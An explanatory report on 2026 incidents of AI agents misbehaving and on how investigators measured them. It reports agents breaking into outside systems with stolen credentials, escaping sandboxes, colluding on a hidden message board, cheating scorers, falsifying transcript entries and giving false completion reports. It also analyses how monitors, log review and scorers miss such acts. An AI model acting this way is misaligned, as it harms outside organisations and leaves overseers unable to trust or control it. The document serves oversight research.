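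Mythos 5's results varied widely with the test conditions. It went out of bounds in 21% of runs at AISI and took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs in Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercise, but Anthropic's search of real evaluations found only one break-in by it. Comparing different models on the same test is more informative. In the capture-the-flag simulation, Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs. That is an improvement on Mythos 5, but neither figure is a forecast of how often customers will see such actions.

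### What changes with product safeguards

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's ExploitGym results, where attacks on infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the harness and instructions from its products. The test was the same, so the difference must come from the harness and instructions. An estimate for a finished product that is based on a stripped-down test could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100.

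The finding of a 100-fold reduction doesn't give a rate for the product without a starting rate. It could mean a fall from 50% to 0.5% or from 0.1% to 0.001%, and the difference matters a great deal to an operator running millions of agents. AISI's 8.2% can't serve as the starting rate, because AISI used different tasks and mostly other companies' models, and it counted lying to a maintainer as well as attacks on infrastructure.

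The result also may not extend to milder breaches. OpenAI measured attacks on infrastructure, which a product's instructions can explicitly forbid. It is harder to write an instruction that covers deleting the wrong branches or cancelling a stranger's gym class. And many businesses run OpenAI's models in their own harnesses with their own instructions, so they would not automatically get the same protection.

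Anthropic tested its product safeguards on its three main incidents. The cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two. These tools stop an action after the model has chosen it, so they could work even if the model's inclinations had not changed. Three incidents are too few to estimate how often these tools would fail.

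The closest figure to a rate for routine work comes from OpenAI, where a monitor built on GPT-5.4 reviewed tens of millions of records of the company's own coding agents at work. According to AiNews's summary of the results, deception and circumventing restrictions each affected less than 1% of the traffic. That could still be nearly 100,000 records in every 10 million, or far fewer. The figure also depends on what the monitor flags.

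AISI says there is no clear indication of activity like its incident happening outside testing. That is consistent with these figures and with the posts on X if "like its incident" means a sustained effort to deceive strangers and plant malicious code. AISI's statement does not mean that agents stay within their limits in ordinary use.

### Nineteen incidents or tens of thousands?

OpenAI's published total of incidents keeps rising. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reported on September 17 that the company had disclosed six cases and plans for a framework for such disclosures. By October, OpenAI's reporting page listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian report from Financiarul that cites Fortune. The incidents dated from January to October 6, and most happened in May or June.

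Four of the 19 were new that week, and OpenAI had discovered three of those only in August or September. In one, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found someone's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something the model needed. In another, which OpenAI rated critical, a model that was supposed to look up public information got into an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. The total mostly reflects how far the review has got, so its growth does not show that agents behaved worse in October than in June.

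OpenAI's review is also far from finished. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data and had informed more than 100 organisations. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) says this figure covers notices sent by September 26. The figure may be consistent with the 19 incidents, because one incident can affect many organisations.

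Fortune (2026) reported in September that outside researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to 12 more websites. On one, a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to leave links for one another.

Anthropic has counted four break-in incidents during evaluations, in seven runs. It has described milder cases separately, and plans to publish such findings regularly and state its criteria for what it reports.

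Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Scoop*, an Axios article of September 26, which says that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure comes from unnamed sources, and both companies' published totals are far lower. It covers steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts and some tests in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

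With a definition that broad, tens of thousands of cases is easy to believe. Anthropic found knowingly broken constraints in 1.7% to 4.1% of training episodes. At those rates, 10,000 cases would take roughly 250,000 to 600,000 episodes, and Mills' sources say that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Mills also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. Those tests could not be solved any other way, so a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts even if the model never tried to escape in ordinary use.

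The large number and the small ones can therefore all be right. Comparing them requires knowing how many of the tens of thousands reached a real system, which neither company has published.

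## Can an agent's own account of its work be trusted?

Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can count it, and many users know only what the agent tells them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. By his account, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When he asked, the agent admitted the deletion but said Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the feature anyway, and it worked.

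If he had believed the agent, he would have given up on recoverable data. The reason for the agent's false statement is unclear. It may have had no information about the feature and produced a plausible answer, or it may have misunderstood something it had read.

### Four ways a final report can be wrong

A report can be honest about a failed task. *MCAIR* (2026), a method for detecting false completion reports, counts a report as unfaithful only if it leads the user to believe that the agent did what the task required when it did not. An agent that cannot open a file and answers from a web search instead still gives a faithful report if it tells the user what it did. Under this definition, a report on a successful task can get details wrong without counting as unfaithful.

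Sometimes an agent doesn't notice an effect of its work, or doesn't notice that the work had no effect. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared project. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It really had merged and tested the code, but it had uploaded the result to the project's main repository. The pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy, so it hadn't changed.

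An agent can also lose earlier context. If the harness condenses a long transcript and leaves out a failed test, the agent may later report that every test passed, with nothing in its prompt to contradict it. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute 4.3% of the breakdowns they studied to lost context. In one case, an agent deleted something the developer had asked it to keep. The figure covers every kind of breakdown, so it doesn't show how often lost context leads to a false report.

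An agent may also invent a plausible account of its work. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output in both practice cases. This might have been true, but the agent had never run that version, so it had no observation to support the claim.

Finally, an agent can make a claim it had reason to know was false. In the same test, the model Qwen3.6 reported that all the citations its agent produced were valid, one round after a judge had told it that none matched. This does not prove that the model lied, because a model can fail to use information in its prompt. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found many similar cases when 11 models were given tasks with broken tools or missing files. When the file-reading tool returned only errors, the share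 of answers that did not mention the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. Some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves and presented it as the download.

### Telling the causes apart

The same false sentence can have any of these causes, so an investigator has to know what was in the agent's prompt when it wrote the report.

| Cause | What the prompt contained | A test that would help |
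|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed effect | Real successes, but no check of the effect itself | Have the agent check, and see whether it corrects the report |
| Lost context | No trace of something that earlier prompts included | Restore the missing part and have the agent write the report again |
| Invention | Nothing that supports or contradicts the claim | Search the full transcript for any source of the claim |
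| Knowing falsehood | Evidence against the claim, perhaps with reasoning about how to hide it | Vary whether the agent expects someone to check |

Studies of research papers written by agents have found many false results, but *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that these studies do not separate numbers that no experiment produced from real numbers reported for the wrong experiment. Searching the transcript for a false number can help tell the two apart. If the number appears elsewhere in the transcript, the agent probably mixed up two results, and if it doesn't, the agent probably made it up.

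Investigators often lack the evidence to tell why an agent misreported its work. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 48% of the misreporting cases they studied. For breakdowns in general, two human reviewers given the same records agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

### Comparing reports with results

Agents' reports on ordinary programming work often seem to contain false or unsupported claims. Yang and colleagues sampled reports from sessions that developers had chosen to make public and compared each one with the transcript up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one such claim.

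The rate per claim is lower. The researchers also built a detector and tested it on 2,356 claims. Its published error rates imply that about 480 of those claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. The reports averaged nearly six claims each. If every claim had an independent one-in-five chance of being unfaithful, roughly 70% of reports would contain at least one unfaithful claim. The true figure is about half that, so the unfaithful claims must be concentrated in some of the reports. A developer who finds one therefore has good reason to check the rest of that report.

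*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower kind of claim that is easy to check. The researchers asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example for security flaws in a billing service, and to explain what the review had covered. They then used the transcripts to see which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only there. Each collection was small enough to fit in the model's prompt, so a lack of space could not explain unread files.

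Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted that the review was partial in only 152. In 55% of all runs, therefore, the agent's report would have misled a user who relied on it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had seen something from every file.

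Agents told to share the work with subagents read more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they did not disclose this in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. Using subagents also makes it harder to tell which agent made the false claim. The main agent may read only a subagent's summary and repeat an error that it had no way to notice.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior.

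*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found a much lower rate in simulated customer service, where the agent has to make changes such as rebooking a flight and a program checks the database afterwards. Across 9,876 conversations with eight models, the agents failed in 1,730. They claimed success in 616 of these, which is 36% of failures but only 6% of all conversations.

The rate was also much lower in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Agents claimed success in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, compared with 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. A simple explanation is that the customer told the agents the problem was still there, so they knew more when they wrote their last message. They might instead have been more careful because they expected to be caught. Advani warns that one such setting is too few to show that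 checking caused the difference.

Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, the record did not support nine of the reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion, though with so few reports, the true error rate for admissions could still be as high as 13%. Lemkin's agent was wrong because it was too pessimistic, so users should also check a claim that something is impossible when a lot depends on it.

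It is less clear whether agents' reports are getting worse. Tang and colleagues found misreporting in 22.6% of 16,118 breakdowns between developers and agents, and its share grew from February 2025 to April 2026. But breakdowns per user message fell over the same period, so misreporting may not have become more common. The study also counted only breakdowns that a developer objected to in the conversation, which excludes false reports that the developer believed.

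### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, offers more evidence of agents knowingly breaking rules or misleading people. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used agents. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

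METR assessed what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It tested their abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a METR researcher also spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model to test the company's monitoring. METR concluded that agents at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

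The 44 incidents were part of METR's evidence on whether agents would attempt harm. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from the reports Anthropic publishes with its models. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it discloses, so the list can't be used to compare companies. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

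It scored each incident for overreach and for deception, placing the incident in one of four tiers based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the incidents within each tier.

Several of the incidents combine a broken constraint with an incentive to hide it. 80,000 Hours describes one in which Opus 4.6 had to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, but the account for it had no credit left. The agent acknowledged that the instructions required GPT-3.5, but noted that the scorer tested only the output. It found a free model online and used that instead.

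secureainow, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, describes an agent that offered a fake screenshot of a web application as proof that it had finished. Another agent accidentally saw the correct answer to its task and then widened the margin of error in its own answer so that it would not look "implausibly tight". An unnoticed effect or lost context could not explain that change, because the agent made it in response to how the result would look to someone else. Researchers also found internal activity in the model associated with avoiding suspicion.

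According to secureainow, 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. 80,000 Hours reports that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made the task hard enough. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents faced with hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to complete them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

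METR adds that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every one. However, the list could only include incidents that someone caught. The finding is also weak evidence about later agents, some of which altered parts of their transcripts during the July attack on Hugging Face.

### How training can reward a convincing report

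Suppose an agent has reviewed only half the files it was given. A scorer gives 1 point to a report of a complete review and 0.3 to a report that admits the gap. It checks the transcript in one case out of five and gives 0 to any false claim it catches. A false claim then scores 0.8 on average, so training reinforces it over the honest report. The scorer would have to catch over 70% of false claims for the honest report to score higher. If it gave caught claims −1 instead of 0, catching just over 35% would be enough.

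Real scorers may not catch that many. Advani tested five language models as judges of whether customer-service agents had succeeded. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. Yang and colleagues had better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Given the transcript and a simple request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. Their detector, which uses the same model with detailed guidance on what to check, caught 87%. In the example, an agent would still gain more from false claims than from honesty if the scorer caught 60% of them, but not if it caught 87%.

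There is some direct evidence that this has happened in training. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete file reviews. Those reviews were tedious but possible, so the result suggests that honesty about impossible tasks may not carry over to possible tasks left unfinished. It doesn't show that the training failed on impossible tasks.

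Smyth and colleagues also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, in which case the scorer was never fooled. Some models could have learned to finish tasks and others only to say they had finished, and training would have rewarded both equally. The two kinds of model would behave differently only on harder work after release. A better scorer would then help only if developers also trained the model on tasks it was likely to leave unfinished. The study did not test either explanation.

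### Does the chain of thought give the real reasons?

A chain of thought is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the action. An explanation can be accurate but unfaithful. Suppose an agent deletes a folder because the scorer will not check it, but writes that the folder is out of date. Even if that is true, the explanation is unfaithful if the agent would have kept the folder had the scorer been going to check it.

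Researchers can test this by changing a prompt in a way that alters a model's answer, then checking whether its written reasoning, or chain of thought, mentions the change. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* described an experiment in which models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

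Those models are now old, and a hint is unusually easy to use without writing anything about it. But on long tasks, a model has to write some of its reasoning down, because it can do only a limited amount without writing. METR found that the most advanced models in its 2026 assessment relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and that none could work through a long chain of steps without it. The researcher who acted as a misbehaving model at Anthropic fooled or disabled monitors with modest effort, but METR thinks they would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his notes, the closest human equivalent of a chain of thought.

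This makes it hard for an agent to hide a complicated plan, but a motive takes far less reasoning. An agent breaking into a server may have to write out its steps without writing why it thinks the break-in is acceptable. The chain of thought is therefore probably better evidence of what an agent is trying to do than of why.

The value of a model's chain of thought also depends on training. If developers rewarded reasoning that looked good, models would have an incentive to make it convincing, as they do with final reports. The companies told METR they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, and OpenAI tries to avoid training on it at all. But OpenAI has said GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

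In the 2026 investigations, agents were often candid in their chains of thought. In the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents wrote openly about fooling the scorer. Some discussed altering their transcripts but did not seem interested in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen the reasoning too. The investigators would have found it very hard to learn from the network traffic alone that many agents were looking for information about the scorer, or that they knew the attack was outside their task.

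The agents' candour may depend on their believing that nobody would grade their reasoning. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the agents not to worry about scorers reading their chains of thought. If so, developers could lose this evidence if they start grading the reasoning.

An agent that is candid about one thing in its chain of thought may still be unreliable about others, as Anthropic found when it relied too heavily on its models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. An admission such as "this is out of scope" deserves more weight than a claim that the targets are fake, because it gives the agent a reason to stop rather than continue.

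A chain of thought with no sign of a bad motive is weaker evidence. Suppose 10% of agents have a bad motive, and those agents write it down 25% of the time, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned its hints. After reading a clean chain of thought, an investigator should lower the probability of a bad motive only from 10% to about 8%. If agents wrote down their bad motives 90% of the time, the probability would fall to about 1%. Nobody has measured how often the models involved in the 2026 incidents write down such motives.

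## Why can system logs miss what an agent did?

System logs depend less on an agent's honesty than its chain of thought or final report does, because the operating system, network equipment or an outside service writes them. But an action may not be logged at all, or its entry may not show why the action was taken or who took it. The agent may also falsify the entry, and even a correct entry helps only if somebody reads it.

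All of this happened during the Hugging Face attack or in the weeks around it. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and colleagues checked how complete and trustworthy their own evidence was. They relied mostly on transcripts, which come from the harness, and a copy of the agents' message board. Both have the same weaknesses as system logs.

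### Activity that no entry describes

A transcript records each command as one entry, even if the command starts other programs. If one of those programs keeps running in the background, the harness may complete the entry within a second, while the program contacts servers for hours.

METR found that one agent had run a command that started a background program, which posted to the message board whenever a common archiving tool ran. The command is in the transcript, but the program posted one message many hours later, about three and a half hours after the transcript's last entry. To predict that message, a reader would have had to study the program's code and know when the archiving tool would run. A system log of every program on the machine could have recorded the posting, but an investigator would also have needed to know which program had started which to connect it to the agent's command.

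The agent was probably still working when the message appeared, in which case the end of its transcript is missing. The investigators don't know how many other transcripts stop early.

Crashes also left gaps in the transcripts. The agents' environments sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript and its memory of that period. Anything it had posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written and noted in its chain of thought that it did not remember sending them. Most of the transcripts are missing at least a little activity, and the investigators estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

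Agents also communicated outside the main board, by leaving messages in other parts of the package server and passing files to one another through an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on the server, which METR found plausible but did not check carefully. METR's searches suggest that agents sent few messages outside the server. But OpenAI had picked most of the transcripts because the agents in them used the main board, so the searches were likely to miss agents that used only other channels.

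The record also has a gap at the beginning. When OpenAI replaced the package server on July 6, the messages on the old board disappeared from the running system. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but METR received only one transcript from before the change. For the ten days before that, METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

### How much of the evidence was missing?

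An incomplete set of transcripts can look complete. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They contained a lot of information about the attack but no indication of how much was missing.

To test how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages from the message board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of these to an agent. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six. It then tried the same with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for agents that the search missed, the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

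OpenAI responded with a larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simpler rule. The set included every ExploitGym run from July 7 to July 13 whose transcript mentioned both the main board's location and the prefix that agents put on their messages. This added 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then drew another 100 messages, excluding file fragments. For each message, an AI agent searched the transcripts for the exact tool call that wrote it, and tried other methods if the first search failed.

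It found the tool call for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that had probably written the message, or the script that had sent it, but not the moment of writing. Some of these messages came after the agent's transcript had ended, and two came from a period that a reset had wiped. It could not trace one message to anyone.

METR estimates from these results that agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the set contains only a bit over 90% of that activity because parts of the agents' transcripts are missing.

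If an investigator traces 92 messages out of a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of traceable messages runs from about 85% to 96%. If the true share were 85%, the standard deviation would be about 3.6 messages, so 92 would be about two standard deviations above the expected 85. If the true share were 96%, the standard deviation would be about 2 messages, so 92 would be about two standard deviations below the expected 96.

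By the same method, METR's 93 messages give an interval of about 86% to 97%. With the six messages that METR traced only to an agent or script, the count is 99 and the interval is just under 95% to almost 100%. "Well over 95%" is a fair best estimate, though the sample alone can't quite rule out a slightly lower figure.

The sample can only measure the coverage of messages that survived on the main board. It could not have included any message that an agent had deleted. If an agent broke into a server without posting about it, the break-in would not have affected the result.

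The totals suggest that some agents may have taken part in the attack without using the main board. The two sets add up to 1,481 transcripts, but the investigators had only about 1,300 different ones, so roughly 180 were in both sets. That leaves about 100 transcripts that OpenAI first picked for signs of the intrusion but that the search for the main board did not find. Some of these may have fallen outside the dates or come from other evaluations, but others may belong to such agents.

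### When did each action happen?

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available. A transcript still shows the order of one agent's actions, but to find out whether one agent copied another, an investigator has to compare when actions happened across two transcripts.

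The investigators estimated times from moments when an agent saw the current time, for instance in a web server's reply, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, they would place step 110 at 14:05. That estimate would be off if one of those steps was a long wait. Many of these clues existed only because the agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to.

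To test the method, the investigators hid known times one at a time and predicted each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. This is somewhat easier than estimating the unknown times, because known times tend to cluster. But OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were correct to within a few minutes.

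That is accurate enough to chart an attack that lasted days, but not always to show which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent that made the practice popular. The investigators could not tell whether other agents had ignored these earlier attempts or whether the times were wrong. Another falsified call appeared to predate the board, and they attributed this to an error.

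### Entries without a purpose

OpenAI's list of key events begins with a file that agents wrote to its package server on April 20, 2026, at 07:59 UTC, 18 days before the agent with the spreadsheet task left its file there. The list doesn't include what the April file contained or why an agent wrote it. The file may have been an early attempt to communicate or, like the May file, a by-product of something else, and a log of file writes would look the same in either case.

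Agents' messages were also hard to interpret without context. METR's team at first thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a phase of some joint project. On their third visit to OpenAI, when they had more transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to one of the main organisers.

The same problem affected a count of alarm messages. Some agents left scripts running that would post an alarm when the scorer opened a particular file. Agents testing these scripts sometimes set off the alarm by opening the file themselves, then apologised to the others for the confusion. These accidental alarms looked much like real ones, and the investigators expect that most of the 351 alarms they counted were false.

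An agent may also write misleading text that ends up in the log. One agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. An accurate log of that submission could still mislead someone who read only the label. This was one of the few cases METR found in which an agent seemed to be hiding something from people.

### Entries without an author

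Until early July, many of OpenAI's agents used the same credential for the package server, so an entry under that credential did not show which agent made it. The time of the entry may not help much to identify the agent. Suppose 1,200 agents share a credential and each writes to the server once an hour, which is about 100 writes every five minutes. If an investigator knows when each agent acted only to within a few minutes, dozens of agents could have made a given write.

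The content of a write may identify the agent that made it. METR's team could trace most messages because the text was distinctive and often included a name. But a request for a popular software package would be almost identical whichever agent sent it, so if one turned out to matter, an investigator might never learn which agent was responsible.

The name on a message did not prove who sent it either, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it had not intended. Agents responded by signing some messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the non-file messages on the board. In one case, an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

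This problem was harder for Hugging Face because the agents used credentials that its users had exposed, so those requests would be logged under those users' names. One agent chose a stolen credential because the account behind it looked more established. Agents also sent some traffic through a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, so those requests did not come directly from OpenAI.

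The two companies identified the attacker by comparing records. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials it had found in the agents' storage account. Hugging Face recognised two of them and reported that its own investigation had also turned up the storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server. Together, these matches are much better evidence than the exposed credentials alone, which another attacker could have found.

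### False entries in transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) contain falsified tool calls, where the recorded command or result differs from what really happened. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. When agents explained their interest in tampering, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer they expected, not people.

Many more agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts than succeeded. At least 20% expressed a clear interest, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. Some agents also edited or deleted logs inside their own sandboxes, but this did not affect the transcripts METR received, which came from a separate system. METR found no case in which an agent had changed an earlier entry in those transcripts.

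The figure of 96 is a minimum because the search missed several cases the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that founded the board. Nobody measured what share of cases the search caught. If it caught 60%, the true number would be 96 ÷ 0.6 = 160 transcripts, or about 12%.

It is harder to tell whether any agent tampered on a larger scale, because good tampering would leave little trace. The investigators argue that agents would not have gone straight from crude tests to a perfect forgery, so there should have been cases in between. This argument is reasonable, especially since agents discussed their methods openly on the board, but it relies partly on a search that missed simple cases.

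METR also could not rule out that an agent had edited a transcript after the fact, because agents took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13. Agents might have changed the board too, since they had administrator rights on the system that ran it by the time OpenAI copied it on July 20. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. Because agents also had little reason to do so, METR thinks significant changes are unlikely. But it had no transcripts from the days when the agents had the most access.

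### Can METR and OpenAI both be right?

OpenAI agrees that agents tried to tamper with their records, mostly to fool automated graders. But it says no attempt it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found false tool calls in transcripts that OpenAI had given it.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read another record that the agents did not reach. OpenAI has not described such a record. METR guesses that a scoring model would have read transcripts like the ones METR received, which makes this explanation less likely.

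OpenAI may instead mean that no agent changed or erased anything already in the log. METR also found no evidence that any did. In this reading, the harness stored exactly what it received, but what it received was false, so a monitor that trusted a falsified result would be wrong about what the agent had done. This seems the most natural way to reconcile the two reports, though it makes "affected" a misleading word.

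A third possibility is that OpenAI was thinking of the false entries' consequences. Its version of ExploitGym had no scorer that read transcripts, so the entries could not have changed a grade. This interpretation would not explain the reference to monitors.

The evidence supports what OpenAI said about erasing or rewriting log entries, but not what it said about false results. No independent group has tested the statement directly, because METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own and had no mandate to check OpenAI's. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing the 96 transcripts with whatever its monitors read.

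### Records that did not lead to action

Investigators can sometimes find an accurate record of an incident from weeks or months before anyone responded to it.

| Event | Date | When the responsible company discovered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents gained administrator rights on OpenAI's package server | June 26 | July 5 | 9 days |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
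| Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the police | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real system | January | August | About 7 months |

People at OpenAI did read some of the early records. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The June 27 alert came from a tool that had detected agents scanning the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, that the evaluation did not need to stop.

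OpenAI does not explain the advice. One plausible reason is that scanning a network looks normal in a cybersecurity evaluation, where agents are supposed to attack things. When OpenAI was repairing the server in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

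The agents' chains of thought contained more warnings, but OpenAI had focused its monitoring of them on its internal coding agents rather than on research. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for, and staff let the evaluation continue even after the June alert.

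Anthropic's first search, in July, missed the transcripts of the January attack. Anthropic says it used AI agents for that search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR's investigation.

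The affected organisations did not always notice the activity either. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents in July, it had made contact with two of the three victims, and neither had detected the activity. Their logs may have lacked the evidence, or nobody may have checked them.

The Philadelphia police also had a record of the false tip from the day it arrived, but their system had marked it as spam, so nobody assessed it. Anthropic alerted them 81 days after the tip arrived, nine days after finding it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Khaleej Times, citing Axios, reports that the White House has since told AI companies that they must notify those affected by such incidents and correct the problems. A duty to notify could have shortened only the last nine days, because Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72.

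Better detection may also produce more alerts than people can handle. Suppose a company runs a million agents and 10 of them do something seriously wrong. A monitor catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 agents. Only about one alert in 1,100 is real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, and the person doing it would quickly learn to expect false alarms.

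### AI agents as log readers

Nobody could have read all the evidence on the Hugging Face attack unaided, because the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. A model could read the same amount in a little over three minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest rate OpenAI allowed the investigators. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, which required OpenAI to switch off the filters that normally block help with hacking.

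The AI agents' results needed a lot of checking. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings, so people again had to choose what to read.

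Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When it summarised the case of the malicious code labelled as diagnostics, it did not make clear that the label was deceptive. The investigators asked another AI agent to review the case, and that agent replied that the first summary might have overstated the concern, because the agent in the transcript had received approval from the message board. The board consisted of other agents, most of which were taking part in the attack. Anthropic's monitor seems to have had a similar weakness, since it flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when it could not see the model's reasoning.

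A model that reads logs could also lie about them. Sol was one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, and 122 of the transcripts in the larger set came from Sol itself. METR did not notice any lies in Sol's analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed them. METR also worries that reading about agents that colluded could have made Sol more likely to cover for them.

The investigators think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes. But they could not have done a similar investigation in their six days on OpenAI's premises without AI.

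Running a search again helps only if the second reader makes different mistakes. If two independent readers each miss 40% of cases at random, they will both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases. Two copies of one model may miss the same cases, so together they could still miss 40%.

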